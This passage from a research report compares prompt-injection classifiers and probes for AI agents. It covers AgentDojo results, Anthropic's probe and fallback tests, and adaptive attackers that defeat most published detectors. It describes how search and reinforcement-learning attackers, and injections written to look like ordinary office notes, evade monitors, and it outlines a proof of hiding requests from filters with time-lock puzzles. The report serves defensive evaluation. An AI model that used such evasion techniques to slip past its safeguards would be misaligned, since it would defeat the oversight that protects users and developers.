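| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. It is less clear whether it is also the most robust. It had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single discovery, so chance could easily explain its lead. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests. Expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

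The same approach would help with rare injections. Suppose a first stage catches 98% of injections and flags 5% of harmless results. It would escalate 980 injected results and 49,950 harmless ones from the 1,000,000 tool results in the earlier example. Suppose the second stage catches 95% of the injections it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless results. It would raise 931 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so 65% of alarms would be real instead of 15%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the second stage is more likely to wrongly flag harmless results that the first stage also flagged.

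A cascade also shortens delays, which matter more in an agent that checks dozens of results one after another. If a small classifier takes 15 milliseconds and a judge takes 1.5 seconds, escalating 5% of results gives an average of 90 milliseconds per result. Checking 50 results would take 4.5 seconds, compared with 75 seconds if the judge checked them all.

In return, the first stage limits what the whole system can catch. The second stage never receives an attack that the first one passes, however good the second stage is. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to escalate nearly all attacks, and the second has to remove most of the resulting false alarms. (Auto mode's staged classifier in Claude Code follows the same pattern.)

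A classifier that reads the input and output together is harder to adapt to agents. In a chat, the prompt shows what the user is trying to obtain. An agent's input also includes tool results written by strangers. The developer has to either show the classifier this text, which could manipulate it, or withhold evidence it could use.

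## How much classifiers reduce attack success: benchmarks and deployed agents

Researchers attack the same agent with the classifier off and then on, and compare the attack success rate and the agent's utility each time, because a classifier's detection rate does not measure how much safer it makes an agent.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many of the published comparisons use AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker's goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals, for example, make 144 pairs. The four settings together have 97 tasks, 27 goals and 629 pairs.

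Suppose the user asks the banking agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants a payment to a different account. The benchmark tests this pair as follows:

1. The software creates a simulated bank with accounts, past transactions and a file containing the bill.
2. It inserts the injection into data that the agent has to read for the task, such as the bill itself.
3. The agent runs until it gives a final answer.
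4. A short program written for the user's task checks whether the right amount went to the right account.
5. A second program, written for the attacker's goal, checks whether the attacker got the payment.

The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's check passes, and utility under attack is the share in which the user's check passes. AgentDojo measures clean utility separately, by running the 97 tasks without injections. An agent that pays both the bill and the attacker passes both checks. If a classifier stops the agent before it pays anyone, both checks fail, so blocking lowers both attack success and utility under attack.

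AgentDojo uses ordinary code for grading, so an injection cannot manipulate the grader as it might a language model acting as judge. But if an agent tries to follow the attacker's instructions and makes a mistake, the benchmark counts the attack as a failure. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a weak agent as well as a resistant one. The benchmark is also small enough that each clean task is worth about one percentage point of utility, so chance could explain a difference of a point or two.

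### LlamaFirewall's classifiers, alone and combined

Chennabasappa and colleagues used AgentDojo to test the two main classifiers in LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of guards. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text, while AlignmentCheck checks the record of a run for signs that the agent's goal has changed.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
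| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 prevented 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and reduced utility by less than one point. (It prevented 81.2% in Meta's comparison of detectors, probably because that test let each detector's threshold reduce utility by up to 3%.) AlignmentCheck prevented 84%, but the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks. Together they prevented 90% and reduced utility only slightly more than AlignmentCheck alone.

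The two classifiers seem to miss mostly different attacks. If their misses were independent, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded against both together, not far below the actual 1.75%. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.16 between their misses, much lower than the 0.646 that researchers found for two similar jailbreak probes. This estimate is rough because only about 11 of 629 attacks succeeded, but it supports combining a classifier that reads incoming text with one that follows the agent's behaviour.

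Whether AlignmentCheck is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection, and the classifier reduces utility on clean tasks by as much as it did in Meta's test. Over a million tasks, adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 would prevent about 58 successful attacks and leave about 43,000 more tasks unfinished. That might be acceptable for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

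Meta ran this test on its own product, with attacks written beforehand. The unprotected agent completed fewer than half of the tasks, whereas GPT-4o completed about 80% in later tests by other teams. A more capable agent would complete more tasks that false alarms could interrupt, and it is better able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

### Prompt Guard 2 in later comparisons

Outside researchers have since tested the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 with other agents. The table shows their results alongside Meta's, including the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifier prevented.

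| Test | Without the classifier | With it | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chennabasappa and colleagues, AgentDojo | 17.6% | 7.5% | 57% |
| Dhouib and colleagues, AgentDojo with Gemma | 39.5% | 16.1% | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 42.2% | 25.9% | 39% |
| Dhouib and colleagues, AgentDyn with Gemma | 53.4% | 37.9% | 29% |

Meta's figure holds up in one of the outside tests, but the benefit is only half as large on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. The wording of the attacks probably explains some of the variation. Prompt Guard 2 misses most plainly worded requests, so its result depends heavily on how many attacks explicitly try to override earlier instructions.

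Defenses vary even more in how many user tasks they stop the agent from completing. On AgentDyn, Prompt Guard 2 prevented about 16 successful attacks in every 100 attacked runs, but the agent also completed about 21 fewer user tasks, mostly because this implementation deletes flagged tool results in full. RAISED, which trains the agent's model instead of adding a classifier, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 1.0% without a similar drop in completed tasks.

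All of these comparisons replay fixed attacks against research agents. A company that runs a commercial agent can test the complete product, including safeguards that outsiders cannot switch off.

### How Anthropic tests its agents

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most detailed published results of this kind. Anthropic tested the model in three kinds of work, with and without the probes that scan tool results for injections.

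| | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 | 110 |
| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Attacker | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | Shade | Professional testers |
| How the attacks were developed | Training on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | Optimisation on the same test cases | Testing against Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Safeguard switched on | Probes | Probes | Auto mode: probes and an action classifier |

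In computer use, the agent operates a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. The browser test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose agent can control a browser. Anthropic selected browser environments in which the agent was sure to encounter the injection, and a program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked.

The coding and computer-use tests favour the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

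In another respect, the tests favour the defence. Anthropic says the attackers were developed against earlier models and does not mention training them against the probes. The results therefore show how well the probes stop attacks designed to fool a model, which is easier than stopping attacks that are also optimised against the probes.

### Results with and without safeguards

The results for Fable 5.1 range from no improvement to complete protection. The second coding test used a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

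| Test | Successful attempts: without | Successful attempts: with | Scenarios broken: without | Scenarios broken: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, with auto mode | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes stopped a little over three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. About one attempt in 50 still worked for the first attacker, but one in eight did for the stronger version. With 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in nine scenarios out of ten.

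The computer-use result provides almost no information about the probes. Without them, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which left hardly anything to improve.

The browser test had the best result in the table. Anthropic recorded 29 successful attempts without safeguards and none with auto mode. Because the test covered only 110 scenarios, an attacker given ten attempts at each might still succeed in as many as about 3% of similar scenarios. The test also switched on the probes and the action classifier together, so it didn't measure the effect of either alone. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, and the unprotected configuration exists only for testing.

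Auto mode did nearly as well with the other three models. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Without safeguards, testers had succeeded against Fable 5 in 18 of the 110 scenarios. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, so the test is weaker evidence of how auto mode would handle a serious theft.

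### Where the probes hardly helped

The benefit of a probe can depend on the model it protects. The table gives the other models' results against the stronger coding attacker. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Successful attempts prevented | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 36 of 40 |
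| Fable 5, thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 84.94% | 17.00% | 80% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 35 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% | 40 of 40 |

Without probes, Sonnet 5 with thinking was by far the most robust of these models. With probes, it was slightly easier to attack than Fable 5.1, because the probes blocked only 19% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against it.

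The probes prevented an even smaller share of attacks when Sonnet 5 had thinking off, although the model was much easier to attack in that setting. This counts against one possible explanation for the probes' small effect, which is that Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious attacks and leaves only subtle ones that the probes also miss. If the problem of overlapping errors also arose in this way between a classifier and the model it guards, the probes should have prevented a larger share with thinking off, because they would have had more obvious attacks to catch.

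The probes did help Sonnet 5 in computer use without thinking, where they reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 4.86% to 1.04%. Anthropic does not explain the difference. It may be partly because Sonnet 5 answered every coding request itself, while an older model answered many of the requests sent to the other models.

Probes gave less consistent protection in computer use than in coding. For Fable 5, they lowered attack success only from 2.50% to 1.93%. For Opus 5 without thinking, they lowered it from 3.57% to 3.29%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from four to five. Probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the increase probably reflects chance differences between runs. Chance probably also explains why attack success against Sonnet 5 without thinking rose from 0.15% to 0.20% in the first coding test.

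### Why the two success rates differ so much

Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 cluster in certain scenarios with the probes on, as they do without them. The first attacker broke 18 of the 40 scenarios, but would have broken about 39 if every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success. On average, about 4.6% of attempts worked in the 18 broken scenarios, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 22.

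The average of 2.05% therefore describes neither group well. An attacker with 20 attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in a typical scenario from the vulnerable group, but might never succeed in a scenario from the other group. Developers cannot tell from the average which group an agent belongs to, so they have to test the tasks and tools that the agent uses.

Clustering also explains why, in the harder coding test, the probes sharply reduced the success rate per attempt but only slightly reduced the rate per scenario. Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded about 120 times in the average broken scenario. Preventing three-quarters of those successes still leaves about 30, and one is enough for the scenario to count as broken.

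If an attacker sends one email to each of a thousand companies, however, the success rate per attempt is the better measure, and the probes lower it a great deal.

### When one safeguard undermines another

The coding results may include responses from older models as well as Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.1's misuse classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead if the flag is for a cyberattack, and Opus 5 answers if it is for biology. In September, Anthropic left this fallback on during its injection tests for the first time, so that the results would match what users experience.

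Coding work triggered the cyberattack classifier so often that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the first coding test. About 9.77% of those requests led to a successful attack, but none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself did.

| Model requested | Answers from Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts without probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% |
| Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% |
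| Opus 5, thinking | 57% | 2.68% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0% | 0.3% |

The attack success rate rises with the share of answers from the older model. Anthropic attributes almost the entire gap between the Fable models and the other two to the fallback to that model. Most of Sonnet 5's apparent advantage over Fable 5.1 in this test, about 30-fold, is a difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and all the successful attacks were among those. Since 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, roughly 89% of the attempts Opus 4.8 answered must have succeeded. That is close to the 90.93% recorded for Opus 5, where attacks succeeded against both its own answers and the older model's.

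The browser test shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The session switched to an older model in about 16% of attempts, which included 21 of the 29 successful ones. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of the attempts with a switch and 0.9% of those without one. Twenty of the 21 successes were against Opus 4.8, as was the one attack that got past auto mode when Fable 5 was the model under test.

This is probably partly because the fallback sent requests to a model much like the ones the attackers had practised on. The testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8, and Shade trained on earlier Claude models. The misuse classifiers also did not route requests at random, and the older fallback model was no easier to attack than Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark.

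The fall in attack success from 9.26% to 2.05% mainly shows how well probes protect Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 gave nearly all the answers in the test without probes. Fable 5.1's own answers had no successful attacks for the probes to prevent. The combined rates are still the right ones for estimating a user's risk, since the user gets whichever model answers.

The problem arose because the safeguards were meant for different threats, and each worked as intended. Handing a suspicious request to a less capable model limits how much help a malicious user can get with hacking. But if the user is innocent and the suspicious text comes from an outsider, the switch makes the agent easier to hijack. A product could instead stop the task, though this would interrupt more legitimate work, or choose a fallback model that is both less capable and resistant to injection. Anthropic says it is working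 on how its classifiers interact.

Later models still use a fallback. Blake (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* that the misuse classifiers for Claude Opus 5.5 can send an agent's requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Each response has a field that identifies the model that produced it, but a company that doesn't record this field could easily miss the change. It might then attribute the results of its injection tests to the wrong model.

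### How the results have changed

Earlier results from 2026 suggest caution about any attack success rate of zero. VentureBeat reported that in the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker was succeeding in nearly every coding scenario against newer models. The attacker had improved and the fallback had added a weakness, so this does not mean that the models had become worse at resisting injections.

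Computer use was the weak point in February. With thinking on, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The September test had 14 scenarios, and these percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. Attackers broke only two scenarios against Fable 5.1, with or without probes. If the attackers were similarly strong, nearly all of this improvement came from the models rather than the classifiers.

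For browser agents, by contrast, Anthropic's safeguards provided most of the protection with Opus 4.8, reducing the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. In July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. In the September test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 scenarios when its safeguards were off, and in none with auto mode.

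The older "without thinking" results for the Claude 5 models are also not a sound baseline for comparisons across the year. Gray Swan found that those runs had let the model decide when to think, although they were labelled as having thinking switched off. The September figures correct this error.

Anthropic has released two more models since then. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also says the model is more resistant than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and its system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The detailed rates for Fable 5.1 therefore describe one product in September, and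 the probes, fallback rules and models may all have changed since.

### What other developers disclose

In February, VentureBeat presented Anthropic's level of detail as unusual, and it still seems to be. To compare agents, a buyer would need from each developer the attack success rate with and without safeguards, the number of attempts, and a description of how the attacks were developed. No comparable figures appear to be public for agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4.

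OpenAI's October figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injections does not separate the model's own resistance from the effect of any classifier around it. Because it is a single rate, it also does not show whether the successful attacks were spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few where an attacker could reliably succeed.

Meta has published more about its classifiers than about its products. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and repeat the AgentDojo test, which outsiders cannot do with Anthropic's probes. Several teams have done so, and their tests showed how much the results vary between agents. Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production, but Meta's AgentDojo results come from a simulated office and bank, so they don't show how often the guards stop attacks on the company's own agents.

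Google has measured how common injections are on the public web and sells a hosted classifier, Model Armor. Neither shows how much the safeguards inside Google's own agents reduce attack success, since the web measurements only count malicious pages and Model Armor may differ from those safeguards. Outside tests such as PromptArmor's FrontierBreach can show that an attack on a Gemini model succeeds, but not how much Google's internal safeguards contribute, because outside testers cannot switch them off.

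Anthropic's tables for Fable 5.1 include neither utility nor the probes' false positive rate, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work was lost in lowering the attack success rates. This matters because Prompt Guard 2 prevented similar shares of attacks in two AgentDojo tests, but the agent lost almost none of the users' tasks in one and a third of them in the other. In March, Anthropic published false positive rates for auto mode's action classifier, but it measured them on its own employees' ordinary coding work. Nobody has published both the false positive rate and the rate of missed attacks for a deployed agent's complete set of classifiers, measured on the same tasks.

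## What happens when attackers adapt to the classifier

Most of the tests described so far replay fixed attacks that people wrote without knowing which defence they would face. An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds, and may also know how the defence works. Adaptive attacks have succeeded more than 90% of the time against several defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack.

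### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest test comes from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. (Nasr and colleagues took the work to the USENIX Security conference in 2026.)

The study used four kinds of attacker, which all repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them.

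| Attacker | How it revises the text | Feedback it receives | Defences attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the model's weights to calculate which changes would help | The model's internal numbers | One jailbreak defence |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model on the attempts that score best | The target's output and a score based on its token probabilities | StruQ, DataSentinel and both jailbreak defences |
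| Search | Has a language model rewrite promising attempts | The agent's output, a grade from 1 to 10 and, for detectors, the detector's score and verdict | The other eight |
| People | By hand | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether the attack worked | Five of those eight |

The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new candidate attacks eight at a time, and could query the agent up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. These conditions deliberately favour the attacker. Security researchers usually assume an attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware offers little lasting protection.

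The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 AgentDojo challenges, participants wrote the text that would appear in a tool result. They saw no detector scores, and the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be running. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people had a reason to keep revising after their first success.

### How the defences fared

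The table shows the search attacker's results against agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template. The last column covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
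| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

None of the five classifiers stopped the search attacker in more than about three scenarios in ten. Prompt Guard 2 raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 13 to 21, a small obstacle for a program that can make hundreds of queries. PIGuard resisted best, but it cut the number of clean tasks the agent completed by about half. A real product might need a much higher threshold, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its modest robustness at that setting.

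Attackers can succeed even more often when they know a defence's design. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without information about its design. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had that information and could write text that had a different effect in each of MELON's two runs.

DataSentinel failed in every case. The researchers gave the agent one task, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make it do another, such as detecting spam. The agent did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and DataSentinel raised no alarm. DataSentinel had been trained against a simulated attacker, so the result is discouraging for that method, which covers only the kinds of attack that the simulated attacker can find.

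Defences without a separate classifier did no better. The search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. It succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which had let through 2% of fixed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case tested.

A static benchmark might have led a developer to conclude, wrongly, that GPT-5 Mini needed no protection. The fixed attack never worked on the model, with or without a defence, but the search attacker succeeded against the unprotected model in 75% of scenarios. Adding Prompt Guard 2 left that rate unchanged, while PIGuard lowered it to 49%.

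People did better than the programs. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

Most individual submissions failed. With MELON on, 0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model, under a rule that also required the agent to finish the user's task. For one version of Gemini, MELON cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Prompt Guard 2, the rate rose for five of the six models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. The classifier probably did not help the attackers, who may have reused what they had learned on the undefended version. Each comparison also covers only one pair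 of tasks.

### Attacks that read like office notes

Many of the texts that got past the detectors resemble ordinary workplace messages, such as an organiser's update to a calendar event or a reminder about company procedure. They don't mention earlier instructions, and their requests look routine. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector given such a text out of context can flag it only by also flagging many harmless ones. The results for PIGuard fit this explanation, since it was the most resistant detector and also one of the two that did most damage to legitimate work.

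They still see detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. However, the adaptive attacks also worked against combinations of detectors. In related work on harmful requests from users, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that staged attacks succeeded 71% of the time against a pair of input and output classifiers, while a standard attack succeeded 0% of the time.

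Commercial systems can also do well in a test and then fail against a determined attacker. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that his attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of runs. Attacks on the same setup had a 0% success rate in an earlier commissioned test of 72 scenarios. Anthropic says auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security.

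### Whether newer defences do better

In March 2026, *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same detectors, along with newer defences, against an attacker that receives less information. Its attack generator, a trained copy of the small model Qwen3-4B, could query the defended system and read the answers but received no detector scores. He and colleagues later used this generator in their training experiments.

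When a defence blocks nearly everything, such an attacker has almost no successes to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning then tends to settle on a few phrases that worked and stop exploring. PISmith encourages more variety while successes are rare and gives each success more weight in training. Against a small version of Meta SecAlign, these two changes raised the success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 87%. Fixed attacks had succeeded only 4% to 7% of the time, so the model's apparent robustness depended almost entirely on the attack used.

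The next table shows results for five defences, averaged over 13 sets of question-answering, summarisation and code-completion tasks. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B did the user's tasks. The fixed attack combines several known techniques.

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | PISmith: one attempt | PISmith: at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
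| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |

PromptArmor gave no protection against PISmith, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the adaptive test run by PromptArmor's own developers. A stronger guard model might do better. The injected tasks, such as recommending a product or falsely telling the user that their subscription had expired, were also less conspicuous than a bank transfer.

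DataFilter and DataSentinel resisted adaptive attacks best, but they also reduced task completion the most. Yin and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested combines high utility with strong resistance to these attacks. Still, DataFilter withstood all ten of the attacker's attempts in more than a quarter of cases. The success rate was 49% per attempt, and at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 71% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in almost every case.

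PISmith was less successful against agents that had to choose tools and fill in the right details. On AgentDojo, with no separate classifier, single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano succeeded 24% of the time, compared with at most 2% for fixed attacks. Training the attacker on a wider range of agent tasks raised the rate to 52%, so the 24% rate reflected the attacker's limited training as well as the model's resistance.

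An attacker like this can also help the defence. Yin and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacked, and used it in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 failed several times less often than the previous model on its hardest test of direct injections. This is evidence that the approach can improve the agent's own model, and a developer could try it with a classifier too.

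### What an attacker learns between attempts

An attacker with many attempts could succeed through luck alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presented a benchmark at ICML that separated luck from learning. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each from a different developer, served as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each round. The benchmark used no separate classifiers, and the defenders produced written answers and decisions without running real tools.

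| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Repetition alone would not explain this increase. The average first-round rate was about 0.3%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success about 5% of the time, less than half the attackers' 11.4%. The success rate was still rising when the rounds ended.

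A smaller experiment tested the effect of memory directly. In three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could read their earlier attempts and the defender's answers, and none when they could not.

The benchmark also shows why one fix rarely covers every attack. Opus 4.6 was the weakest of the three models at protecting a secret, failing in 30 of 60 contests, but a forged claim of authority in another scenario never worked against it. The forgery worked against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, while attacks on the secret worked in only three. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to trust the main task over later additions, attacks based on false authority went from succeeding in 23 of 90 contests to none. Attacks on the secret succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

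### What the text alone cannot settle

Better training would not remove all of a classifier's errors, because the same words can be an attack in one inbox and a legitimate request in another. Suppose 100 companies each receive the same email asking for last month's invoices to be sent to an outside auditor. At 90 of them, the user has told the assistant to handle the auditor's requests, and at the other ten, the sender is a fraud. A classifier that reads only the email gives all 100 copies the same score, so it either raises 90 false alarms or misses ten attacks.

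More generally, if a share q of a text's appearances are legitimate, any fixed rule that uses only the text must be wrong in at least

min(q, 1 − q)

of those appearances. This limit is zero for a text that only an attacker would write, and it reaches 50% when the text is equally likely to be legitimate or hostile. An adaptive attacker gains by moving from the first kind of text towards the second, which is what the office notes in the experiments did.

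Giving the classifier the user's request helps it detect attacks, since a request to summarise an inbox gives no reason to send invoices anywhere. It helps less when the request is broad, because many actions could plausibly be part of the task. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for thorough research into the day's emails about a process for new employees.

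Even a precise request may omit the fact that matters, as in the earlier case of the accountant's false address. OpenAI compares the classifier's task to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. It reports that filters placed between the agent and the outside world usually don't catch fully developed attacks of this kind. To detect the false address, a classifier would need access to the user's contacts or some other trusted record, however well it could read the email.

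### A proof that some models cannot be filtered

Filters also face a mathematical limit, even when the difference between harmful and harmless text is precisely defined. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that inspect a prompt before a language model receives it. The paper deals with harmful requests from users, but an instruction hidden in an email would raise the same difficulty.

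Their main theorem begins with any source of innocent prompts, G, that produces enough variety. It states that there exist a language model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, about as fast as G, with two properties:

- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
- If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

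In the formal version, a parameter t sets how much work M′ does for each token. For some fixed ε between 0 and 1, any filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε beats guessing by a margin that shrinks towards zero as the cryptography gets stronger. M′ also behaves exactly like an ordinary model on almost every innocent prompt, so routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

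A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve. The one in the proof uses a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a random number r. Its solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the result of squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Without p and q, there is no known way to skip steps or divide the work among many processors. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

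For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. A solver has to start from r and square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's creator can instead calculate that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the same answer from 2^4 = 16. In the proof, the primes are enormous, and t is chosen so that the model can finish the squaring but the filter cannot.

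G′ encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution, and the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model normally uses random digits to choose among likely next words, so G′ runs the innocent source with these digits instead. The resulting prompts read like ordinary ones and have almost the same statistics. M′ recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A faster filter might also recover the digits, but without time to solve the puzzle it cannot distinguish them from random ones.

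A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues point out that this would remove much of the reason for using a separate filter. It would be about as expensive to run as the model, and someone would have to make sure that it was safe too. They prove related results for filters that rewrite prompts and filters that inspect answers. The result for answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise.

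The theorem shows that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior of the one they construct may be contrived. Ordinary models have no built-in procedure for extracting digits from a prompt's wording and solving puzzles with them. The proof does not estimate how often a real filter fails. It also does not explain the failures in the adaptive tests, where many successful attacks were in plain English that a small classifier could process.

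The theorem also applies only to filters outside the model. A probe that reads the agent's own hidden states benefits from the model's computation, so the theorem leaves open whether an effective probe exists. Despite the result for answers, a program can still find a known password in an agent's output, because that kind of harm is easy to recognise.

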